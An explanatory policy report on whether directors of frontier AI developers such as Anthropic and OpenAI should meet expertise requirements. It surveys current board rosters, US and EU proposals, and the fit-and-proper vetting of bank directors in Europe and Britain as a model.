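# Fitness and expertise requirements for directors of frontier AI developers

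## What do directors of AI companies do, and who sits on these boards now?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google's parent Alphabet; Meta; and xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. Each company has a board of directors, rarely more than fifteen people, that appoints, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive. Fitness and expertise requirements are rules about who may join such a board. A rule might require knowledge of AI safety or experience in managing risk, and it might let a regulator reject a candidate. Bank directors in many countries face rules of this kind, as do the people who run nuclear plants. Directors of US AI developers face hardly any, and whether they should depends a good deal on what they do.

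### What a board decides and what it leaves to others

Under Delaware's corporation statute, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, the board directs the company's business. In practice, most boards meet about four to ten times a year and leave daily management to the chief executive. They delegate detailed checking of the accounts, pay, nominations and sometimes risk or safety to committees of a few directors each. The full board keeps a few tasks for itself. At venture-backed startups, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), these include hiring and firing senior managers, approving budgets and pay, and advising on long-term choices such as a sale of the company.

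Most directors of large companies are non-executives, who are not part of management and usually have another job. An independent director is a non-executive with no financial, employment or family ties that could bias their judgment of management. Non-executives work mainly from papers that management writes, so much of the skill is noticing what is missing.

The board's strongest power over a chief executive is dismissal. A majority vote is enough, without proof of wrongdoing, though the executive's contract may make it expensive. Directors can also cut the executive's pay, refuse a budget, commission an outside review or delay a product. Dismissal is not always effective. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors who dismissed him could expect him to replace them. At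 Anthropic, the power to choose directors is split. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a single share held by the seven co-founders has carried 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote since the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, and that vote fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, fills the other four.

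### What the law asks of a director

Delaware law sets almost no qualifications for directors. A director must be a human being, not another company, and need not own any shares. A company may add qualifications in its charter or bylaws, so an AI developer could adopt an expertise rule without waiting for a new law. Texas, where SpaceX has been incorporated since 2024, has much the same provision.

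Stock exchanges add some conditions, mostly about independence. A listed company normally needs a majority of independent directors and an audit committee whose members can read financial statements. The majority rule does not apply to a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, identifies Anthropic as a controlled company.

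The law sets more rules for how directors act once they are on the board. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing and bad faith. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, but Delaware courts find a breach only in gross negligence. Most large companies also waive damages for such breaches in their charters, as the state's corporation statute allows. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care.

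Directors also have a duty of oversight, which Delaware courts treat as part of the duty of loyalty. It dates from the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and not to ignore the warnings it produces. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed, regardless of whether any director knew microbiology, because the complaint described a board with no committee, schedule or regular process for hearing about food safety.

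Qualifications test what a person knows before they become a director, while courts apply legal duties to what a director has already done, usually only if a shareholder sues. A director who cannot follow a test report on an AI model can still meet the duty of care by asking for the report, reading it and trusting the staff who wrote it. Expertise can also make a director's legal position worse. In the 2004 *Emerging Communications* case, a Delaware judge held one director liable for approving an unfair price, partly because he should have recognised the problem given his financial training.

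### Three corporate forms

Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations. Their directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and may spend money on safety if they can connect it to the company's long-run value. That connection is usually easy to make, and courts rarely question it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its S-1, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly building and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors have wide discretion in striking this balance, because only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over it, and a director who made an informed and disinterested decision will nearly always win.

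The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and chooses its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, which is a stricter rule than Anthropic's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, describes this rule as the most important concession that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. None of these forms requires a director to know anything about AI. They change what directors may consider, but a director who has to put safety first still needs some way to tell whether a model is safe.

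### Who sits on the boards

The table sorts directors by career. A director counts as having a relevant background if they have worked in AI research or AI safety, been in charge of risk management, held a senior post in national security or cybersecurity, or been a senior executive in banking, insurance, medicines, aviation or spaceflight, where companies need a regulator's licence or approval. Degrees, seats on other boards and running an AI company do not count. Each person counts once in the total.

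| Board | AI research or AI safety | Risk management, security or regulated industry | Other members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (October 2026, one seat vacant) | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Vas Narasimhan | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Yasmin Razavi | 3 of 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation (2025 board plus later appointments) | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | Paul Nakasone, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman | 7 of 11 |
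| OpenAI Group (same basis, voting members) | None | The same five | The same four | 5 of 9 |
| Alphabet (as elected in mid-2025) | None | Marty Chávez, Roger Ferguson, Robin Washington | John Hennessy, Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Sundar Pichai, Frances Arnold, John Doerr, Ram Shriram | 3 of 10 |
| Meta (as elected in mid-2025) | None | Robert Kimmitt, Dina Powell McCormick (left the board in December 2025) | Mark Zuckerberg, Peggy Alford, Marc Andreessen, John Arnold, Patrick Collison, John Elkann, Drew Houston, Nancy Killefer, Charlie Songhurst, Hock Tan, Tracey Travis, Dana White, Tony Xu | 2 of 15 |
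| SpaceX, owner of xAI (before its 2026 listing) | None among those named here | Elon Musk, Gwynne Shotwell | Investors including Antonio Gracias and Luke Nosek | At least 2 |

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists its six directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) attributes the vacancy to the resignation of the software executive Jay Kreps in May. Longterm Wiki reproduces OpenAI's own description of its structure after the restructuring, which lists eight Foundation directors. The OpenAI Foundation later added the heads of two banks, Vélez of Nubank and Vince of BNY, to both boards.

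On these rosters, no non-executive director with a background in AI research or AI safety votes on the board of an operating company. Anthropic's two directors with such a background are its chief executive and its president, whom the board is meant to oversee. OpenAI's two sit one level up, on the nonprofit's board. Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that board in August 2024 and kept his seat in the 2025 restructuring, but he is only an observer on the Group's board. The OpenAI Foundation gave the same arrangement to Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and has since tested frontier models for the US government.

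The two observers can do more than that role suggests, because both sit on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and which governs safety practices across OpenAI. OpenAI has in effect put its technical expertise into a committee and left the company's board to generalists. This may be a sensible division of labour, but none of the nine people who vote on the Group's budget and strategy has done this kind of research.

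The totals also overstate relevant expertise, because most of the directors counted qualify through work in regulated industries. Musk and Shotwell count because rocket launches need a federal licence, but that experience has little to do with judging a language model. Without that category, OpenAI Group's total falls from five to two: Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, and Vince, once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. A looser rule, on the other hand, might add Sergey Brin, who has worked on Google's Gemini models, or the payments executives on Meta's board.

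The reasons companies give for appointing directors fit this picture. When Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined Anthropic's board, Anthropic cited his part in bringing more than 35 new medicines through "one of the most regulated industries". Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, was chosen for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to the Trust's chair in TheWrap's *Reed Hastings Joins Anthropic Board of Directors*. For Liddell, formerly Microsoft's finance chief and a White House deputy chief of staff, Anthropic cited judgment and a record in governance. These are good reasons to appoint a director, but they are not claims to technical knowledge. Only Christiano was openly appointed for his ability to dispute the developers' own account of their safeguards.

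The same pattern holds among the trustees who choose the majority of Anthropic's board. The S-1 describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the four in office in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair judging by the trustees' careers, though these are only a rough guide to what the trustees have since learned.

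### The decisions that need technical judgment

Much of what these boards handle (financing, pay, acquisitions, lawsuits) is familiar to any experienced director, but four kinds of decision are not. A board may make these decisions itself, give them to a committee, or leave them to management and hear about them afterwards.

The most frequent decision is whether to release a model. Before a release, staff test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, and whether its safeguards hold up against people who try to bypass them. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. Directors need to know about the second possibility to ask about it.

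Accepting a risk assessment is a broader judgment, because the assessment combines test results, safeguards and assumptions to reach a conclusion, such as that the risk of catastrophe from a model is low. The weak points tend to be assumptions, such as that attackers have limited skill or that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. Financial training helps directors spot these weaknesses up to a point, because bank risk models fail in similar ways.

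Changes to the safety framework come up less often but stay in force longer. A safety framework is the developer's published set of rules for testing models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. Since the first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, only the board has been able to change it, in consultation with the Trust. Management may propose raising the threshold for stricter security because new evidence shows the old one was too cautious, or because the next model is about to cross it. The proposal can look identical on paper in both cases.

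Stopping a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, is the hardest of the four to fit into a board's meeting schedule. Warning signs can appear between meetings, each day of delay is expensive, and the people who can interpret the signs are the ones who built the model. Realistically, a board can only decide in advance who may stop a run and on what evidence, and then check that this person used that authority when the evidence called for it.

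The case for qualifications is that each of these decisions depends on evidence from management, which the law lets directors trust even if they cannot test it. If nobody on the board can tell a strong safety argument from a weak one, the board's approval adds little assurance. Most of the people a mistake would harm are not shareholders, so they cannot vote the directors out.

The case against expertise requirements is that a director's hardest job is to refuse a determined chief executive, and no certificate shows whether someone has the nerve to do it. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, used to, or hope to, so a strict rule could bring more insiders onto boards and give the other directors a reason to defer to them. Someone would also have to define competence in a field whose experts disagree about how dangerous the models are.

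## What has been proposed for AI developers, and what does the law already require?

Since 2023, lawmakers and scholars have written a great deal about governing AI developers, but little about who sits on their boards. The fullest proposal for an expertise rule takes up a few pages near the end of an article by Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who studied the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

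### A board committee of safety experts

Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. The committee's three members would all be independent directors and AI safety experts. The company could draw them from universities, AI laboratories or elsewhere in the private sector.

The proposed safety committee is based on the audit committee of a US listed company, which oversees the accounts, reviews them with management and the outside auditors, and handles complaints about accounting. Federal rules also require the company to disclose whether a financial expert sits on its audit committee. To address AI risk, the safety committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding management to it. Its members would have to keep their knowledge of AI's risks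 and benefits current, with help from experts inside and outside the company. They would also take on extra duties for "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

Under the proposal, the full board would decide on releases, and this committee could only make recommendations. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can delay a release until developers address its concerns, but no law requires OpenAI to appoint experts to it.

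Fan and Nguyen based their case mostly on events at OpenAI. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter telling the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Six months later Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, resigned, and several other safety staff left around then. Fan and Nguyen concluded that putting a nonprofit in charge of a company had not protected safety, and that an ordinary board with a specialist committee would do better.

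This history only partly supports an expertise rule. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors who remained on the board when it dismissed Altman, so the board that employees accused included one of the best-known researchers in the field. The proposed rule would have kept him off the safety committee because an employee is not independent. The resignations support the proposal better, since safety staff who felt that management was ignoring them might have had more success with three directors who understood the work.

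### What the proposal leaves open

The article specifies no degree, length of experience or test that would make someone an AI safety expert. A specialist in protecting models from theft and a researcher who studies deception in models could both claim to be experts, but each might be unable to judge the other's evidence. It is unclear whether a respected machine learning researcher who finds catastrophic risk far-fetched would qualify. If so, a company that wanted a committee to raise few objections would have reason to appoint three such researchers.

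Nobody would check the appointments. Fan and Nguyen tentatively suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of AI researchers who would like to serve. This would help companies find candidates, but the researchers would put themselves forward, and the association represents the investors who fund AI startups. Fan and Nguyen themselves warn about conflicts of interest in the small circle of people and funders around these companies. One example is Holden Karnofsky, who helped oversee OpenAI's safety work as a director. He left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic.

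The proposal also sets no penalty. A legislature could fine a company that had no qualified committee, let shareholders sue, or only require the company to disclose that it had no such committee. Under a disclosure rule, the company could still appoint whomever it liked and explain why. Shareholder suits would not help members of the public who own no shares.

The law would also have to specify which companies it covers. Alphabet and Meta are not startups, and Anthropic and xAI have outgrown the label since the article came out. A workable law would probably have to define developers by how much computing power they use or how much they spend, as recent AI laws and bills do.

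The rule would be easy to escape if it were part of state corporate law. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts generally decide questions about a company's board using the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Delaware would therefore have to adopt the rule for it to cover most developers, and Texas would have to adopt it for it to cover SpaceX. A company that disliked the rule could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did when it moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

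Fan and Nguyen admit that the committee would cost young companies money but argue that the danger justifies the expense. Cost looks like the weakest objection now that the leading developers spend billions of dollars on computing. The missing definition is a more serious problem, because without it a company could comply by giving three directors a new title.

### Weaker proposals

Other proposals would check directors' backgrounds, make senior staff answerable, or create a committee without saying who should be on it.

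In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, asked experts from AI developers, universities and civil society for their views on fifty safety practices. These included a permanent board committee on risk and rigorous background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees before they are appointed. Background checks can reveal dishonesty or conflicts of interest, such as a fraud conviction or an undisclosed tie to a competitor, but they reveal little about whether a candidate can follow a safety argument.

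California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models name senior staff responsible for carrying out their safety protocols. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the state's attorney general. This rule was aimed at executives, who know more about the models than directors do but are less free to criticise them. Having to sign would have given an executive a reason to ask questions first, but the bill let the company choose who signed, whatever their training.

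Investors have mostly asked boards to clarify who is responsible for AI. In 2024, a shareholder proposal at Amazon called for a new board committee of independent directors on AI, and another at Alphabet would have added AI to the audit committee's charter, but both failed. Under its 2025 policy, Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused shareholders material harm. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has gone a little further and urged boards to build their own competence in AI. Investors have limited leverage at Meta or Anthropic, however, because insiders can outvote them.

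| Proposal | Who is covered | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Nguyen (2025) | Three directors on a safety committee at each AI startup | Independence and expertise in AI safety | Nobody named |
| Background checks, in the survey by Schuett and colleagues (2023) | Directors, senior executives and key employees | A rigorous check before appointment | The developer |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Senior staff, including the chief technology officer or a superior | Named responsibility and a signed statement of compliance | The state attorney general |
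| Shareholder proposal at Amazon (2024) | Members of a new board committee on AI | Independence | The company and its shareholders |
| Glass Lewis's voting policy (2025) | Directors of companies where AI has caused shareholders material harm | Adequate oversight and response | Glass Lewis, then shareholders |

Of the five proposals, only Fan and Nguyen's makes technical knowledge a condition of a board role. None has a public authority approve directors before appointment, as bank supervisors in many countries do. This may be partly because scholars tend to see the problem as one of motive. Weiss (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, divides it into "greedy shareholder" and "greedy director" problems. If the problem is greed, changing what directors owe and to whom seems the natural remedy, with their training secondary.

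### State laws regulate frameworks and reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains no rule about who may direct an AI developer. It applies most heavily to companies that train models above a threshold of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. A company could meet that requirement by describing a board committee, an executive committee or a single responsible officer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

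Directors appear in one part of the law, which requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers. Developers must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but a director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report. This provision is useful because it gives directors information that management might have preferred to withhold. Its value depends on whether the directors can tell a serious warning from a minor technical dispute.

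New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, much like SB 1047, but it set no standard for their knowledge. The final law creates an office for AI developers within the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already reviews the character and fitness of people who run some of the financial firms it licenses, but the Act does not assign it the same task for directors of AI developers.

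Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor supplies some of the expertise that a board may lack, but the directors still have to decide what to do about the findings.

The internal affairs doctrine, which leaves a company's internal governance to the state where it is incorporated, gives all three states a reason not to regulate boards, because most of the developers they regulate are Delaware companies. A rule about a published framework is also easier to enforce, because an attorney general can compare what a company promised with what it did, without arguing in court about whether a director is an expert.

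In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI's restructuring on terms that bar the chair of the Safety and Security Committee from the operating company's board but let the chair observe its meetings. This protects the chair's independence from the business, but it also means that Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot bring his expertise to the board's votes.

### Bills in Congress would vet verifiers and models

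As introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, roughly five companies, to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to check them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these organisations, receive incident reports and write the detailed rules. Large developers would also have to register and disclose their owners.

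King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it leaves technical standards out of the statute and has the verifiers judge whether each company's framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, so the standard can change as practice improves. The same reasoning counts against writing a fixed list of director qualifications into law. A list written in 2023 might have favored people who knew how to test chatbots, but directors now also need to understand agents that work unsupervised for hours.

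Under the bill, the under secretary would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could conceivably include having a competent board committee. But Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and a developer would probably challenge any attempt to use it to choose directors.

Two rival proposals would involve the government more directly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The main provisions of all three bills concern models, frameworks and outside checks, not directors. If a public official had to approve each release, the board's technical judgment would matter less for that decision,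 though it would still matter for research budgets and models the company uses only internally.

### Europe's code names a committee but no qualifications

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with boards in more detail than any of the American laws. Signing is voluntary, but developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

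Under that chapter, developers commit to defining who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the company. A developer can meet this commitment by giving oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. It must also make an executive responsible for monitoring risk, and that executive must not run research or product development. The board must ensure that the people with these duties get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

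The code sets qualifications for the people who test the models but not for the members of the committee. An evaluator might qualify by having a doctorate, recognised publications or three years of relevant work, or by having developed a widely used test. The drafters were evidently able to describe expertise in AI risk, which weakens the argument that the field is too young for any definition. However, judging a company's overall safety case is a broader task than running a test, so the same criteria would not fully suit directors.

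In Britain, many senior bankers need approval from financial regulators. The House of Commons business committee listed ten gaps in its November 2026 report *Guardrails for growth*, but did not include the qualifications of AI developers' directors.

### The White House accord asks for an independent committee

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess it. An independent committee of the board should then receive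 reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

This is the closest thing to a shared rule about boards that the leading American developers have accepted. It covers independence but not expertise, and it creates no legal duty. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

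In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. The board commitment is weaker, because the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has each company only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The committees could therefore hold that first meeting before any auditor has reported.

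Requirements for independence and expertise can also conflict. An independent committee at Anthropic would have to exclude the chief executive and the president, the only directors with a background in AI research or AI safety. The committee would therefore lack that background unless the company filled its vacant board seat with a researcher. OpenAI is in a better position because it could argue that the Foundation's safety committee, which includes Kolter and Christiano, already satisfies the accord.

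## How do bank supervisors decide whether a director is fit and proper?

The White House accord leaves AI developers free to choose who sits on their safety committees. Large banks in the euro area also choose their own directors, but the European Central Bank (ECB) can reject them. It decides through a fit and proper assessment, a check that a person is competent, honest and sufficiently free of conflicts of interest for the post. The usual justification for this power is that a bank's failure harms depositors, other banks and sometimes taxpayers, most of whom have no say in who runs it.

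The basic rules come from Article 91 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which each member state writes into its own law, sometimes with additions. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) explains how supervisors apply them. The guide is not binding, and supervisors judge much case by case, so it helps to follow one imaginary candidate through the procedure.

### The bank goes first

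Suppose a large bank wants a non-executive director who understands cyberattacks. It picks a woman who has run security at a telephone company for eight years and has never worked in finance.

A bank has to assess a candidate for director before it asks a supervisor to, because the ECB holds banks primarily responsible for their directors' suitability. If the bank is satisfied, it sends a file to the national supervisor, which works on the case with the ECB. The file contains a questionnaire, the candidate's CV and criminal record, a list of her other posts with the time each one takes, and a description of her ties to the bank and its clients, suppliers and competitors.

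The bank must also confirm in writing that she is suitable. If she has too little experience, the bank has to explain what makes up for it. If she has been involved in legal proceedings, the board has to review them and say why it still has confidence in her. This makes it hard for the other directors to claim later that they didn't know about a problem.

### The five criteria

The first criterion is experience. The ECB presumes that an ordinary non-executive has enough after three recent years in a relevant senior management job, one or two levels below a company's top executives. A non-executive chair needs ten years. Every director also needs basic knowledge of seven subjects:

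- banking and financial markets
- regulation
- strategic planning
- risk management
- accounting and auditing
- judging whether a bank's controls work
- interpreting its financial information

The security chief has enough years of experience but lacks the banking knowledge. That does not disqualify her, because missing a threshold only leads to a closer assessment. The ECB can accept a non-executive who still has to learn basic banking after joining if she brings something the bank specifically needs, such as IT experience, she and the bank commit to training, and she meets all the other requirements. An AI developer could use the same arrangement for a former bank supervisor who understood risk but not machine learning.

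Reputation is the second criterion, and the standard is the same for small banks as for large ones. Suppose a regulator fined the telephone company three years ago over a data breach. The ECB would ask whether the candidate was personally involved, which could include failing to act on a problem in her department. It would also consider how serious the breach was, how she has behaved since, and whether she can say what she might have done differently. A violation of financial law would count more heavily, because it is closer to a bank director's duties.

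The ECB usually disregards a decision in a past case if it is more than five years old and did not lead to a prison sentence, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A pending criminal case can count against a candidate even though the law presumes her innocent, and so can any sign that she has not been open with supervisors.

The third criterion covers conflicts of interest and independence of mind. The ECB generally treats a conflict as material if a candidate owes the bank more than €200,000, excluding a private mortgage, or owns more than 1 percent of the bank. It also looks at business ties within the past two years and at the interests of close relatives. If the telephone company runs the bank's network, the security chief has a conflict through her job, which she could manage by staying out of decisions about the network contract. The ECB would reject her only if no such arrangement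 could contain the risk.

Independence of mind is harder to check. The ECB wants directors with the courage to challenge colleagues, question executives and resist groupthink. It distinguishes this from formal independence, since a person with no ties to a company may still go along with whatever its chief executive wants. According to a footnote in its guide, independence of mind shows mainly once someone has started the job. The procedure is therefore weakest at assessing the quality a board most needs when it has to refuse a chief executive.

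For the fourth criterion, time commitment, the bank estimates how many days a year the post will take. The ECB compares this with the figures for other members of the same board and for similar banks. For example, it would question a chair who planned to spend less time than the ordinary members. The estimate must cover preparation, travel and training, and directors must be able to give more time in a crisis. EU law also limits how many board seats a director of a large bank may hold.

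The last criterion, collective suitability, is whether the board as a whole has the knowledge the bank needs. The security chief has a stronger case for appointment if nobody else on the board knows much about cyberattacks.

### The interview and the decision

The ECB normally interviews new chief executives and chairs of banking groups' main banks. Interviews are optional for other directors, so it could approve the security chief from documents alone. If it did interview her, it would ask about the bank's main risks, its finances and controls, and the rules it operates under. If it still had doubts, it could hold a second interview focused on specific facts, such as the data breach.

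The ECB can then approve her, reject her, or approve her with a recommendation, an obligation or a condition. A condition is the strictest of the three, because the ECB would have rejected her without it. For example, she might have to finish a banking course within six months or her approval would lapse. The ECB can also set a condition that she must meet before she starts. If the ECB intends to reject her, she and the bank have at least two weeks to respond.

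EU guidelines allow four months for the whole assessment. According to the ECB, national law in some participating countries lets new directors start work before it has authorised them, while in others they must wait. Vetting a director after the appointment makes the supervisor's decision harder, because a refusal then means removing someone who may already have voted on important matters.

The ECB can reassess a director it has already approved if new facts emerge, such as serious failures in the director's area of responsibility, repeated absence from meetings or a crisis at the bank.

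### Why formal refusals are rare

In its annual report on supervision, the ECB (2026) counted 1,672 fit and proper procedures at large banks in 2025. Of these, 67.2 percent concerned members of the board in its supervisory role, who are mostly non-executives. Assessments took 113 days on average. The ECB had concerns about at least one criterion in 40.85 percent of assessments, most often time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest.

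Those concerns seldom led to formal action. In total, 9.15 percent of decisions came with a condition, obligation or recommendation, down from 14.5 percent in 2024. The ECB imposed 27 conditions and 122 obligations and made four recommendations. In another 30 cases, less than 2 percent of the total, the bank withdrew its application after the ECB raised serious doubts or signalled that it might refuse.

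The percentages imply that the ECB had concerns in about 680 assessments. Subtracting the withdrawals and the decisions with conditions or other provisions attached leaves about 500 in which it approved the candidate unconditionally. In some of these cases, the bank may have supplied missing information or the candidate may have given up another post. In others, the ECB may have decided that the concern was minor. The annual figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

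The ECB did not publish the number of formal refusals in 2025, but a low number would not prove that its screening is weak. A refusal can damage a candidate's reputation, so a bank has good reason to withdraw an application before it is refused. Banks also know the criteria and can avoid proposing people who are likely to fail. More effective vetting leads banks to rule out more of these people before applying.

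However, a supervisor that approved almost everyone would also report few refusals. The ECB appears to read the files, since it raised questions about two out of five. But many of its questions concern time commitment and conflicts of interest, which are easier to check than judgment. To show that vetting selects better directors, someone would have to compare how approved candidates performed with how the withdrawn ones would have performed, which nobody can observe.

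### Europe is moving its checks earlier

Since January 2026, the revised Capital Requirements Directive has required large banks to apply to the supervisor before appointing an executive director or chair, even in countries where the supervisor decides after the appointment. The rule doesn't cover ordinary non-executives, so in some countries one like the security chief could still start before the ECB had assessed her.

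The revision also makes supervisors assess the finance chiefs of large banks and the heads of control functions such as risk management, compliance and internal audit. Vetting them may matter as much to the board as vetting directors, because these officers write many of the papers that non-executive directors depend on. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalents would be the people in charge of testing models and approving safeguards.

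In February 2026 the European Banking Authority and the EU's securities regulator published draft guidelines on the new rules (EBA, 2026). They explain how early applications should work and when supervisors have reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering. Separate draft standards set out the minimum contents of the questionnaire, the CV and the bank's own assessment, so that supervisors in different countries receive comparable files. The guidelines also place more weight on digital risks, including AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6* (2026).

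The consultation closed on May 25. In July the EBA still listed the 2021 guidelines as in force. The new ones will replace them when they take effect.

### Britain approves fewer directors in advance

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. Since 2016 both have used the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which requires a person to get approval before taking up a "senior management function". Only some board seats count as senior management functions.

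| Post | Large euro area bank | British bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | ECB decision, normally with an interview | Regulators approve before the person starts |
| Chair of the board | ECB decision, normally with an interview | Regulators approve before the person starts |
| Chair of the risk, audit, pay or nomination committee | ECB decision, interview optional | Regulators approve before the person starts |
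| Senior independent director | ECB decision, interview optional | Regulators approve before the person starts |
| Other non-executive directors | ECB decision, interview optional | The bank assesses the person and notifies the PRA |

Under the previous regime, ordinary non-executives needed approval too. Since 2016 the regulators have concentrated on people with specific personal responsibilities. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in an area the statement covers, the regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The security chief could join a British bank as an ordinary director without a statement or prior approval, but she would need both to chair its risk committee.

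The regulators judge three things: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The bank must first make its own assessment, check the candidate's criminal record and obtain references covering the past six years.

The UK government plans to require advance approval for fewer senior managers. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) proposes letting the regulators choose some senior posts for which a firm would assess the candidate itself and then notify the regulators. People appointed this way would have the same duties as other senior managers, and the regulators could act against them later. The regulators could also require a particular firm to keep seeking approval first. For posts that still need approval, the legal deadline for a decision would fall from three months to two. The regulators already report their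 performance against the two-month deadline.

The government argues, after a decade of experience, that some of the rules burden firms without improving governance or conduct. It wants to halve the regime's burden, speed up recruitment and let regulators concentrate on the most important posts. Most of the 58 responses to its consultation supported more flexibility over prior approval. But this is weak evidence that the change is safe, because banks, insurers and their trade associations sent many of the responses and would save money from it.

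A minority disagreed, warning that standards would vary between firms and that appointments would lose a regulator's objective view. They also warned that a firm might approve an unsuitable person under pressure from its group headquarters, and that regulators might no longer notice how often senior managers leave, which can be an early sign of trouble. These objections would apply with some force to an AI developer with a dominant founder, because the firm's own assessment is worth little if the assessors are afraid to reject a candidate.

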